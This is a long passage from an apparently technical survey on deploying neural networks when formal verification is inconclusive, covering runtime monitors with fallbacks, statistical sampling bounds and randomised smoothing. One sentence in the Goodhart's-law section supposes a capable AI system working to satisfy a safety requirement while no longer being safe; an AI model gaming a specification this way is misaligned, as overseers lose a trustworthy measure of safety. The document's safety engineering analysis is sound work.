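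The certified network may still be the better choice where attacks are likely, because ordinary accuracy doesn't measure how a network handles deliberately altered images. But if the main danger is a mistake on an unaltered photograph, requiring robustness proofs could make the system less safe. Baader and colleagues showed that networks with tight interval bounds can approximate any continuous function, so the loss of accuracy is avoidable in theory, but nobody knows how to train such networks to match ordinary ones on CIFAR-10.

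### Proving the wrong property

A developer who can't prove a property may be tempted to try to prove a weaker one. Reducing the radius, shrinking the input set or dropping a difficult property can turn an "unknown" into a proof without making the network safer. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a related problem, Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. A requirement that tracks safety well in normal use may stop doing so once developers, or a capable AI system, work to satisfy it.

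The obvious safeguard is to have someone other than the developer write the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues add that outsiders can read and challenge a formal specification more easily than an opaque testing process. This helps against deliberate weakening of the specification but not against honest mistakes in it.

ACAS Xu shows how easily such mistakes happen. When Boniol and colleagues checked the ten well-known properties on the exact tables, four failed on at least one table, including property 7, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large. Katz and colleagues had checked some of the properties on only a few networks, so the failures may partly come from applying them more widely than intended. But the tables are the reference for the whole system, so if all ten properties were required everywhere, a network that reproduced the tables perfectly would fail.

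A specification can also leave out what matters most. Bak and Tran point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that most verification work on ACAS Xu looks at single advisories, although the system is meant to keep aircraft apart over a whole encounter. When they analysed the network together with the aircraft's motion, they found the early prototype unsafe. A complete set of proofs about single advisories would not have ruled out an unsafe encounter.

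### When refusal leaves a worse system in place

Blocking a network is safe only if whatever people use instead is safe. Suppose the current system fails ten times per million flights. An unproved replacement has a 90% chance of failing once per million and a 10% chance of failing 50 times. Its expected rate is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9

failures per million, so refusing it would mean about four more expected failures per million flights.

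Collision avoidance is a realistic case. Christensen and colleagues note that the system now in use, TCAS II, often gives false alarms, and that its successor's tables do not fit on current avionics hardware, such as a flight computer with 512 MB of memory. The five decision diagrams take up about 12 MB altogether, so default deny sacrifices very little for encounters with one intruder. If compressed networks were the only way to make the new system fit, refusing them would leave pilots with TCAS II.

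Where no exact alternative exists, refusing deployment means losing the network's benefits, and defenders of the rule can mainly hope to make proofs easier to produce. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that much of the work has to be done only once. After someone has written a good specification and built a verifier that scales, checking the next system should take much less work, whereas a developer has to repeat a thorough test programme for every new model. That seems right for successive versions of one product, but it offers little help to the first developer in a field, who has to develop the specification and the tools.

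### Models without a specification

For a general-purpose language model, the first difficulty is specifying what to prove. "Never give harmful advice" is not a set of inequalities on outputs, and whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete symbolic rules needed to derive guarantees about real-world effects. He adds that even with complete rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for strong guarantees.

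Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof relative to the model still means that the specification holds in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

Including the chance of error at each step makes the guarantee more accurate, but it can also make it very weak. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, the guarantee is 99% after ten steps and only 37% after a thousand. One proposal is to approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before each renewal, which keeps the number of steps per approval small. The risk still adds up over successive periods unless each new check also corrects the world model.

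They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair answer to anyone who prefers testing. But it doesn't produce a specification, and without one, a default-deny rule bans the neural network.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct behaviour face limits in principle, partly because even simple forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. The complexity result is weak support for this, since ReLU verification is also NP-complete and often succeeds in practice. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification as part of a portfolio but thinks many papers promise too much.

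Supporters have also become more modest. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* dropped "guaranteed safe AI" from its title in late 2025, partly because "guarantee" does not convey the idea of several imperfect layers of protection. It distinguishes two problems that a proof leaves open. The first is that the specification may not match the world, as when an attacker steals a secret by measuring a chip's power use, which the proof did not cover. The second is finding out what people want and checking that the specification expresses it.

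### Checking the output instead of the model

The most practical way to handle the missing specification is to leave the large model unverified and check what it produces. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest requiring even an inscrutable AI system to supply a proof with each action it recommends. The proof may be very hard to find, but according to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it. An "unknown" then blocks only that output, and the model can try again.

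This works well when the output has a precise specification. If a model translates a program from one language to another, the requirement is that both programs behave the same way. Other examples from these two papers are a login system that nobody can enter without valid credentials and a DNA synthesiser that cannot produce certain pathogens. Tegmark also describes a toy case in which an automated method extracted the addition algorithm a neural network had learned, rewrote it as ordinary code, and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly.

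AI systems are getting better at supplying such proofs. The newsletter reports a benchmark in which language models had to write code for 12,504 specifications and prove it correct. They succeeded on 27% of the tasks in the language Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. Those results are from 2025, and newer models should do considerably better. As proofs become easier to find, the specification becomes the main bottleneck.

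For open-ended advice, there is still no formula for the gatekeeper to check. The gatekeeper could require a narrower property, for instance that the model's code never writes outside a given folder, but the guarantee would then cover only that property. Refusing an output must also be safe. A coding assistant can return nothing when its program fails the check, but a self-driving car cannot stop steering at full speed because a proof is missing. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want such systems to have a trustworthy backup that can bring them to a safe state.

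## Deploying with a runtime monitor and a fallback

Runtime assurance makes an unproved network usable by limiting what it can do. The network controls the system in normal operation, a simpler monitor checks for danger, and a switch hands control to a trusted fallback before the system crosses a safety boundary. An "unknown" from the verifier then doesn't have to block deployment, because the safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch and the fallback.

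### The Simplex design

Most versions go back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed for control systems around 2000. Each control cycle works roughly like this:

1. The network proposes an action, such as a steering angle.
2. The monitor checks whether the system will stay inside the recovery region until the next check. This region contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe.
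3. If it will, the switch carries out the network's action.
4. If it won't, or if the monitor can't tell, the switch uses the fallback's action instead.

This design is attractive because developers need proofs about only a few small components. They have to show that the monitor reacts in time, that the switch works, and that the fallback keeps the system safe when it starts from any state in the recovery region. The network can be any size, and they can retrain it without repeating those proofs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as constraining the network's authority without trying to make the network fully verifiable.

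Whether the monitor is simpler than the network depends on the task. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for keeping an aircraft on a runway, since the requirement concerns its position and speed, but a monitor that has to recognise pedestrians may need a neural network of its own.

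The design can also compensate for a known defect. In a later talk, Cofer (2023) reports that the verifier Marabou found that a Boeing collision-avoidance network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A default-deny rule would block this network, but under runtime assurance it could still fly if a fallback took over while there was enough room to turn.

### Handing over in time

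A handover prevents harm only if

t_detect + t_switch + t_recover < t_harm

where t_harm is the time from the start of the fault until harm occurs if nothing intervenes. When the recovery itself slows the approach to danger, as braking does, it is easier to compare distances.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes an aircraft that taxis by camera at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, with a network estimating its distance from the centreline and its heading. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulate a similar aircraft that must stay within 6 metres of the centreline. They tolerate errors of up to 1.3 metres and 7 degrees in the network's estimates. If the controller trusts estimates that are wrong by this much, the aircraft may be 1.3 metres off the centreline and pointing 7 degrees away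 from it, with 4.7 metres left to the limit.

At 25 knots, or 12.9 metres per second, it drifts sideways at 12.9 × sin 7°, about 1.6 metres per second, and reaches the limit in three seconds. Suppose the fallback brakes in a straight line with deceleration a. If v is the speed and t the time for detection and switching, the aircraft stays within the limit when

sin 7° · (v·t + v²/2a) < 4.7 metres

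The decelerations in this table are only illustrative:

| Speed | Deceleration | Sideways drift while braking | Time left for detection and switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 knots | 3 m/s² | 3.4 m | 0.9 s |
| 25 knots | 2 m/s² | 5.0 m | None |
| 12.5 knots | 2 m/s² | 1.3 m | 4.4 s |

With 0.9 seconds available, a monitor that runs ten times a second is fast enough, but one that runs once a second may be too late. Both rates are typical of the monitoring tool that *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) applies to a taxiing aircraft. At 25 knots with the weaker deceleration, no monitor is fast enough, so the aircraft has to taxi more slowly or trigger the fallback at a smaller error.

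Cofer therefore describes a taxiing system with three commands: normal, slow and halt. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would stop and orders it to slow down if that point is too close to the edge. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitor time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) also uses a fallback that slows the aircraft, and shows two simulated runs in which it kept the aircraft on the runway where the network alone had steered it off. The extra checks added about 10 milliseconds to each control cycle, reducing the rate from 33 to 25 cycles per second.

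Waiting to see whether a problem persists prevents false alarms but leaves less time to recover. One rule from He and colleagues raises an alarm only if a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasts about ten seconds. At their speed limit of 5 metres per second, the aircraft would drift almost 9 metres in that time, which is within the 12-metre threshold they use in several experiments. But at 25 knots it would drift 22 metres.

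### Monitoring the physical state

The most direct monitor measures the quantity that matters for safety, preferably with sensors that the network doesn't use. In Cofer's demonstration, separate monitors estimate the aircraft's position from GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and the system relies on whichever estimate is the most certain. Designers can build such a monitor without knowing why the network fails. But it reacts only to the consequences of a failure, so it has to trigger well before the system becomes unsafe.

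In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for self-driving cars that looks for obstacles with lidar, a laser scanner. Its detection algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Developers can use this guarantee to compute the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. The guarantee assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles.

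To simulate a network that overlooks obstacles, the researchers recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each table entry comes from ten simulated runs.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes finished, harmless obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With lidar monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
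| With lidar monitor and lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The basic monitor prevented every collision but also stopped the car for a harmless obstacle in nine of ten runs. Ten runs are too few to establish a low miss rate, so the case for its safety depends mostly on the geometric guarantee. When an obstacle is in another lane, the monitor can use lane information from the unproved network to ease off the throttle instead of braking. In a separate simulation, the monitor passed the obstacle's position to a planner that could choose a new route, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

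### Checking a safety certificate during operation

For some systems, distance from a boundary is a poor measure of danger, because a fast-moving system may be beyond saving long before it gets there. A barrier function takes the motion into account. It assigns a number B to every state, which must be zero or more at every starting state and negative at every unsafe one. Wherever B is not negative, it must also satisfy a condition such as

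dB/dt + B ≥ 0

B may then fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

Developers often train a neural network to serve as the barrier function, and then someone has to verify that network. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, tried this for a satellite approaching another satellite. Full verification took 50 seconds for a barrier network with two layers of eight neurons, but ran past two hours for one with eight layers of 16. They therefore built a monitor that verifies only the part of the state space the satellite can reach soon:

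1. From the current state and the known limits on thrust, compute a region that contains every state the satellite can reach within a chosen time.
2. If no unsafe state lies in that region, let the controller continue.
3. Otherwise, find where B is zero in the region and check the barrier conditions there, one on-off pattern of the ReLUs at a time, so that each check is linear and fast.
4. If a check fails, trigger the fallback.

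They also prove that if the monitor observes the system every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds, the monitor must look 2ε + h seconds ahead. Each check must finish within ε seconds. The 2ε term covers one interval while the monitor computes and another before the next result arrives. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a fallback that needs 5 seconds, the monitor must look 5.2 seconds ahead.

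The average check took less than 16 milliseconds in every configuration, well below the 100-millisecond control interval. But the proof holds only if every check meets the deadline, and Henzinger and colleagues note that checks may take longer near the edge of the certified region, where time is shortest. A cautious design would treat a late check as a failed one.

A longer lookahead reveals more errors in the barrier function. These are the results for a network with 16 layers of 16 neurons, which full verification had shown to be invalid:

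| Lookahead | Runs with a warning, of 323 | Average time per check in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 5 | 6.5 ms |
| 8 s | 31 | 5.7 ms |
| 12 s | 68 | 6.5 ms |
| 16 s | 124 | 10.4 ms |
| 20 s | 181 | 8.9 ms |

A warning means that the barrier function is wrong somewhere the satellite might go, but the satellite may not have been in danger. With a 20-second lookahead, the fallback would have interrupted 56% of the runs, and the experiment does not show how many of those were heading toward an unsafe state. The monitor also found violations in the network whose full verification had timed out. Monitoring can therefore settle an inconclusive query, but only by finding a violation.

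This method needs a model of how the system moves. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) instead estimates the change in B from successive observations. If B falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in 0.1 seconds, its rate of change is −1, and −1 + 0.5 is negative, so the monitor raises an alarm. A second version estimates the time left before a violation and warns when that time falls below a threshold. Without a model, neither version can guarantee safety in states it has not observed.

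### Detecting unusual inputs

Networks often fail on inputs unlike their training data, so a monitor can check for such inputs. Sinha and colleagues trained their taxiing network on 40,000 images from clear mornings and then simulated rain, snow and darkness. Their monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests the image is unfamiliar, and the fallback then brakes the aircraft to a stop.

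The hard part is deciding how large an error should trigger an alarm. They recorded 100 runs in which they knew the aircraft's true position, and noted the reconstruction error at the moment the network's estimate first became unacceptable. The monitor compares each new error with these recorded ones. If the recordings contain n such faults, the chance of missing a fault is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + s

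where δ is a setting the developer chooses and s measures how much conditions have changed since the recordings. To get the total below 5% without sounding the alarm all the time, the developer needs at least 20 recorded faults even if s is zero. For 0.1%, the number is 1,000. A monitor for a network that rarely fails is therefore hard to calibrate, unless the developer can provoke failures in simulation.

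In 900 further runs under the same mix of conditions, the miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting. The false-alarm rate was close to zero even with a 5% limit on missed faults. With a 10% limit, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the stops kept it from leaving. The other stops were unnecessary because the aircraft would have stayed on the runway despite the network's error.

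The bound offers little protection in unrecorded conditions, because s may be large there and is hard to estimate. Unfamiliarity is also only a proxy for error. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) points out that most monitors of this type measure such proxies, and that other researchers dispute the accuracy reported for many detectors of deliberate attacks.

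### Checking each input as it arrives

A verifier can serve as a classifier's runtime monitor. For each image, the verifier tries to prove local robustness within a radius δ. The system uses the label if the proof succeeds; otherwise it rejects the label and passes the image to a fallback, such as a person or a slower classifier. An inconclusive result therefore sends only that image to the fallback.

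Suppose an attacker alters an image x by at most δ and the system receives x′. If the verifier proves that the network gives every image within δ of x′ the same label, then the alteration did not change the label, because x is within δ of x′. The label can still be wrong, since the check also passes when the network gives all these images the same wrong label.

Proofs computed before deployment are of almost no use to the runtime monitor. A proof for a test photograph covers only the images within δ of it, and even a second photograph of the same scene will usually differ by more than 2/255 in some pixel, so the verifier has to start again for each image. If the test proof took 1,000 seconds, a camera that takes 25 images per second leaves the verifier 40 milliseconds per image, or 1/25,000 of that time. In a search where most branches still need splitting, this reduction allows about 15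 fewer splits along every branch, so the monitor may have time to compute little more than the initial bounds.

Computing interval bounds takes about twice as long as running the network, so checking a network that runs in 5 milliseconds could take about 10. But these bounds are looser, so they cause more refusals. In the digit tests by Salman and colleagues, fast bounds left 71% of images unproved for a network trained on adversarial examples, about twice as many as exact search did, but only 18% for one trained with a relaxation. Checking every input is therefore much more practical for a network trained to have tight bounds. Actual refusal rates would be slightly lower, because these percentages include all misclassified images, some of which would pass the check.

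Whether an 18% refusal rate is acceptable depends on the fallback and the deadline. An office that sorts 1,000 scanned forms a day could have people read the 180 refused ones, and it would have time to try a slower verifier on them first. A vehicle camera would lose four or five images every second. The controller can reuse its previous estimate when a single image is refused, but consecutive images are similar, so refusals are likely to come in long runs.

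An attacker can make the monitor refuse an input without changing its label. Suppose a classifier gives one label to numbers above 0 and another to numbers below, and the monitor checks that the label stays the same within δ = 0.1 of the input. The input 0.15 passes because everything from 0.05 to 0.25 has the same label. If the attacker shifts it to 0.06, the label is still correct, but the check now covers −0.04 to 0.16 and fails. To rule out such refusals, the verifier would have to be able to prove robustness within 2δ of the original input. Refusing is still better than accepting a label that may be wrong, but an attacker could overwhelm the people who handle refusals or repeatedly stop a vehicle. The fallback therefore needs far more capacity than normal use requires, and operators should investigate any sudden rise in refusals.

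### When the fallback isn't safe

Braking is a good fallback for a taxiing aircraft because a stopped aircraft stays on the runway. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, and even a drone that can land anywhere may come down on a road. Sinha and colleagues simulate a drone that must cross a forbidden strip of ground and can lose its vision on the way. At every step, their controller plans both the route and an emergency landing that doesn't need the camera. The drone slows down before the strip and crosses only once it has a feasible landing on the far side. With a comparison controller that began planning a landing only after the vision failure, the drone came down on the strip.

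Relying on a fallback restricts the network even when nothing goes wrong. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain that the network can operate only where the fallback is certified to be able to recover. They enlarge this region by switching between several fallback controllers. Where no monitor or no fallback works, the aviation standard described in *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, 2021) requires developers to add one or forbid operation. If the forbidden conditions cover most of the intended use, runtime assurance can't replace a proof about the network.

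Each handover can also create a risk, and a system near the threshold may switch back and forth rapidly. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2023) adds delays to prevent this when switching between two taxiing networks. The system switches only after image quality has been poor for at least 10 seconds and the other network has been inactive for at least 20. The paper leaves for future work the jolt at the moment of switching, which may be harmful. Sinha and colleagues' controller avoids repeated switching by never returning control to the network, so one false alarm ends the trip.

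### When the network and the monitor fail together

A monitor doesn't help if it fails for the same reason as the network. Dirt on the lens can affect both a taxiing network and a vision-based monitor that uses the same camera. Cofer's inertial monitor doesn't use the camera, but it takes its starting position from GPS or the vision monitor, so it can inherit an error from either. Running two copies of the same software doesn't solve the problem, because both have the same faults. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear plants, where these shared software faults are the main concern among common-cause failures and the established defence is to use different designs.

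A diverse set of safeguards can include a person. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists common-cause scenarios for a planned flight test of a neural network controller. During the test, a safety pilot on board can take over at any time. A safety pilot works for a test flight, but a fleet of unmanned aircraft would need another independent layer.

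Bansal and colleagues work out when a monitor may use information from the unproved part of the system. Under their rule, the monitor may not use anything that the monitored function depends on, such as a shared preprocessing step, because one fault could then disable both the monitor and the function. A monitor for obstacle detection may use lane detection, since neither takes the other's output as input. This condition seems too weak, because in their experiment both outputs come from the same network and sensors, so a single fault could still corrupt both.

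### The risk that remains

For a rough estimate of the remaining risk, a developer needs four probabilities:

- p, that the network fails dangerously during a trip
- m, that the monitor misses such a failure or reacts too late
- a, that the monitor raises a false alarm on a trip without a failure
- q, that a handover to the fallback ends in harm

With at most one failure or false alarm per trip, the risk per trip is

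R = p·m + [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a]·q

The term p·m covers missed failures, and the rest covers handovers. Suppose the network fails on one trip in 1,000, the monitor misses 1% of failures and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other trips, and one handover in 1,000 ends in harm. Missed failures then cause harm on 10 trips per million and handovers on 21, for a total of 31, compared with 1,000 without a monitor. Nearly all the harm from handovers follows false alarms. Making the monitor more sensitive could therefore increase the total risk, unless the developer also makes the fallback safer.

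The formula assumes that the monitor is no more likely to miss real network failures than the failures used to measure m. If a share c of the network's failures has a cause that also disables the monitor, the risk from missed failures is

p·[c + (1 − c)m]

With c at 5%, missed failures cause harm on about 60 trips per million instead of 10. Even a monitor that caught every failure outside that 5% would leave 50. To get below 50, the developer has to separate the monitor's sensors and software from the network's, or make the network itself fail less often. An inconclusive verification result gives no value for p, so the developer has to estimate p from samples.

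## Accepting statistical evidence

A developer who cannot prove a property can still estimate from samples how often the network violates it. Under a rule that accepts statistical evidence, an inconclusive result doesn't block deployment if the samples show, at a stated confidence level, that the probability of failure is below an agreed limit. Sampling only requires running the network, so it works for networks of any size and type. But a network can violate a property on one input in a trillion and still pass every practical test, so the rule suits accidental failures much better than deliberate attacks.

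### How many samples a developer needs

If a network fails on a random input with probability p, the chance that it handles n independent inputs correctly is

(1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn)

Suppose the developer wants a network this bad to pass the test with probability at most δ. Setting e^(−pn) ≤ δ gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/p

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. The developer therefore needs about 30,000 samples without a failure to show that p is below one in 10,000, and about 3 billion to show that it is below one in a billion.

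Baluta, Chua and colleagues measured about 3 milliseconds per run for large classifiers of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes (*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). At that speed, 30,000 samples take 90 seconds and 3 billion take 104 days on one graphics card. These times apply only to inputs that a program can generate, such as random changes to a stored image, because new photographs with correct labels take far longer to collect.

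A failure during the test weakens the bound but doesn't make it useless. One failure in 30,000 samples raises the 95% bound on the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.6 in 10,000, and two failures raise it to about 2.1 in 10,000. The developer has to fix the number of samples in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep sampling until the results look good.

Retraining and retesting cause the same problem. Suppose a developer trains 20 networks that each fail once in 10,000 inputs, and tests each on 30,000 fresh samples. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. To prevent this, the developer can divide δ by the number of attempts. For 20 attempts, each test then needs about 60,000 samples, only twice as many.

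### What a low failure rate leaves open

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x. The claim that f(x) ≤ 0.9999 on [−1, 1] is false, but only for one input in 10,000, so 30,000 uniform samples miss every violation 5% of the time. If the threshold is 0.999999999, the same number of samples misses every violation 99.997% of the time. A falsifier that follows the slope of f upward finds x = 1 in both cases.

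Sampling can also miss violations in trained networks. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) sampled inputs to a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of its 500 properties, 172 are violated, but ten billion uniform samples per property revealed no violation for eight of these. For each of the eight, the developer could correctly report a 95% confidence bound on the failure rate of three in ten billion, even though the property is false.

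*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) argues that a violation probability is more informative than a verifier's yes or no, because it is zero when no violation exists and otherwise shows how likely one is. But the probability can also be zero when violations exist. For example, the claim f(x) < 1 fails only at x = −1 and x = 1, and a uniform sample has zero probability of hitting either point.

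The bound holds only for the distribution the samples came from. Suppose 1% of the photographs in a driving test show night scenes, and the test establishes a failure rate below one in 10,000. If all the failures happen at night, the network could still fail on 1% of night scenes. A customer who does 30% of their driving at night could see 30 failures in 10,000 scenes, which is 30 times the limit. In general, if no type of input is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the bound gets at most k times worse. If the test included no snow, it gives no bound on failures in snow.

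### Counting violations exactly

In principle, a developer could avoid sampling errors by computing the exact share of inputs that break the requirement. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) is about counting these inputs. This is harder than finding one, as Wurm's networks for logical formulas illustrate. If the inputs are limited to 0 and 1, each violation is a solution of the formula, so counting violations means counting all its solutions.

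Counting solutions is hard even when finding one is easy. If every clause has two parts, a polynomial-time method can find a solution, but counting the solutions is complete for #P, the class that contains the counting versions of all NP problems. A polynomial-time method for counting them would also solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including the detection of backdoor patches that work on all images.

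In branch and bound, a search for a counterexample can stop at the first one it finds, but an exact count has to continue until every remaining piece of the input set is entirely safe, is entirely unsafe, or has a boundary simple enough to measure.

The share of inputs that satisfy a property is much easier to estimate than to compute exactly. About 18,500 samples are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, regardless of the size of the network. But this estimate can't distinguish a property that always holds from one that fails on one input in a trillion, and making that distinction is the original verification problem.

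### Testing against a threshold

A deployment rule usually depends only on whether the failure rate is below a limit. PROVERO, a tool by Baluta and colleagues, tests this directly. The user chooses a limit θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. If the true rate is at most θ, the tool returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the rate is above θ + η, it returns "no" with at least the same probability. If the rate is between θ and θ + η, either result is acceptable.

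Estimating the rate to the required precision can take a huge number of samples. For a limit of 10%, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence, the standard calculation gives 55 million. PROVERO saves samples by trying easier tests first:

1. Test whether the rate is well below the limit, for instance by distinguishing rates under 3% from rates over 6%. If it is clearly under 3%, answer "yes".
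2. Test whether the rate is well above the limit, for instance by distinguishing rates under 15% from rates over 25%. If it is clearly over 25%, answer "no".
3. If neither test settles the question, move the outer values closer to the limit and repeat.
4. When the gaps are as narrow as η, run one last test between θ and θ + η.

Each test gets an equal share of δ, so the chance of an error anywhere in the sequence stays below δ. If the true rate is 30%, the tool needs only 4,246 samples to return "no".

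Baluta and colleagues compared PROVERO with the bounding tool ERAN on 33 digit classifiers. At radii above 0.05, ERAN was inconclusive on more than half of the images. PROVERO gave a definite answer in over 95% of the cases that ERAN left open, using about 80,000 samples and 30 seconds per image on average. ERAN also timed out on all five ImageNet networks, while PROVERO settled more than 98% of its queries on them.

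PROVERO solved an easier problem than verification, so the comparison does not show that sampling is a better verifier. For the digit classifiers, θ was 0.01% and η was 0.1%, so a "yes" ruled out only failure rates above 0.11%, with 99% confidence. About 4,200 samples without a failure would rule out the same rates. PROVERO's longer test has the advantage of rarely rejecting a good network, whereas a network with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would fail the shorter test about a third of the time.

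### Estimating very rare failures

Plain sampling is inefficient for rare failures because nearly every sample is uneventful. The method of Webb and colleagues, called adaptive multi-level splitting, approaches the failure in stages. It needs a score s(x) that measures how close an input comes to a violation and reaches 0 when the violation occurs. For a classifier, this can be the best wrong class's score minus the right class's score. The method works as follows:

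1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the chosen distribution and compute their scores.
2. Find the level that only the top tenth of the scores reach.
3. Discard the other inputs and replace them with copies of the top tenth.
4. Move each copy through 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new inputs, until the level reaches 0 or the estimated probability falls below a chosen cut-off.

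The estimate is the product of the shares that survived at each level:

P(violation) = P₁ · P₂ · … · P_K

For the false claim that |x| ≤ 0.9999, the levels are at about |x| = 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999. Multiplying four factors of one tenth gives the correct probability, one in 10,000. Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes nine levels and about 90 million runs of the network, while plain sampling needs about 3 billion runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

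On the collision network, the method found a counterexample for all 172 violated properties and reported zero for the 328 that hold. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for ten billion plain samples. For an image classifier with about two million parameters, each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

The method gives an estimate but no confidence bound. The estimate is correct on average if the inputs at each level are perfectly random, but a finite number of steps only approximates this. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, decided against using the method because it seemed to have no formal guarantee that holds with high probability. The staged search can also miss a violation in a small pocket surrounded by low scores, because it discards nearby inputs before any of them reaches it. A result of zero is good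 evidence on an ordinary network, but a supplier who can hide counterexamples from an attack may also be able to hide them from this search.

### Bounding the outputs with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses samples to construct a set that should contain nearly all of a network's outputs. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes a simple version that produces a box. In outline:

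1. Draw some training inputs, run the network on them, and use the outputs to choose a centre and a scale for the box.
2. Draw m calibration inputs and give each a score that measures how far its output lies from the centre.
3. Sort the scores and choose one near the top.
4. Take the box of all outputs whose score is no higher than the chosen one.
5. Check whether every point in the box meets the requirement.

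The calibration inputs must come from the distribution that the guarantee covers, though the training inputs can come from any distribution. If the developer chooses the ℓ-th lowest of the m scores, a new output falls inside the box with probability at least ℓ/(m + 1), averaged over possible calibration samples. If they choose the highest score, the chance that the box misses more than a share ε of future outputs is at most (1 − ε)^m. This is the basic sampling formula again, so a limit of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence still takes about 30,000 calibration samples.

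The developer could get the same bound by counting failures directly. The box is more useful when there are many requirements to check, or when another component needs to know the range of outputs. But it can make the result inconclusive. Suppose a network outputs ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and their sum must not exceed 1.5. For x in [−1, 1], the samples produce a box that extends to almost 1 along each axis. The corner where both outputs are almost 1 breaks the requirement, although none of the samples did. Interval arithmetic fails here for the same reason.

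*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki et al., 2026) includes a conformal mode for problems where deterministic verification is intractable, as does its Python successor, n2v. Both tools can also produce ordinary proofs, so anyone who relies on an "unsat" from them needs to know which mode produced it.

### When a sampling tool reports "unsat"

SobolBox, the 2026 entrant that infers "unsat" from samples, provides no statistical guarantee. According to Ladner and colleagues, it samples points evenly across the input set, refines the most extreme outputs with two optimisers, and then searches near the results for counterexamples.

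The formula (1 − p)^n does not apply here because the points are not independent random samples. The optimisers make the search better at finding violations, but nobody knows how likely it is to miss one. SobolBox got credit for 204 "unsat" answers in the regular track, but only nine were on the 21 image-generator queries, where it also got both its penalties. If both penalties were for false proofs, about 1% of its "unsat" answers were wrong over all benchmarks, but 18% were wrong on the image generators. A developer can't assume that a good record on one kind of network will carry over to another.

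For networks with binary inputs and outputs, SobolBox uses a different search and never reports "unsat", because a random search can't prove that a property holds everywhere. Its ordinary mode can't prove this either. With 30,000 independent samples and no failure, the tool could instead have reported a failure rate below one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, a weaker but justified claim. A deployment record should keep such results separate from proofs and state the distribution, the number of samples, the bound and the confidence level.

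### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses samples to get a guarantee that covers every input within a radius, including those an attacker would choose. It replaces the base classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each colour value in the image.

Suppose f returns the most common class with probability at least p_A under this noise, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same label to every image within Euclidean distance

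R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

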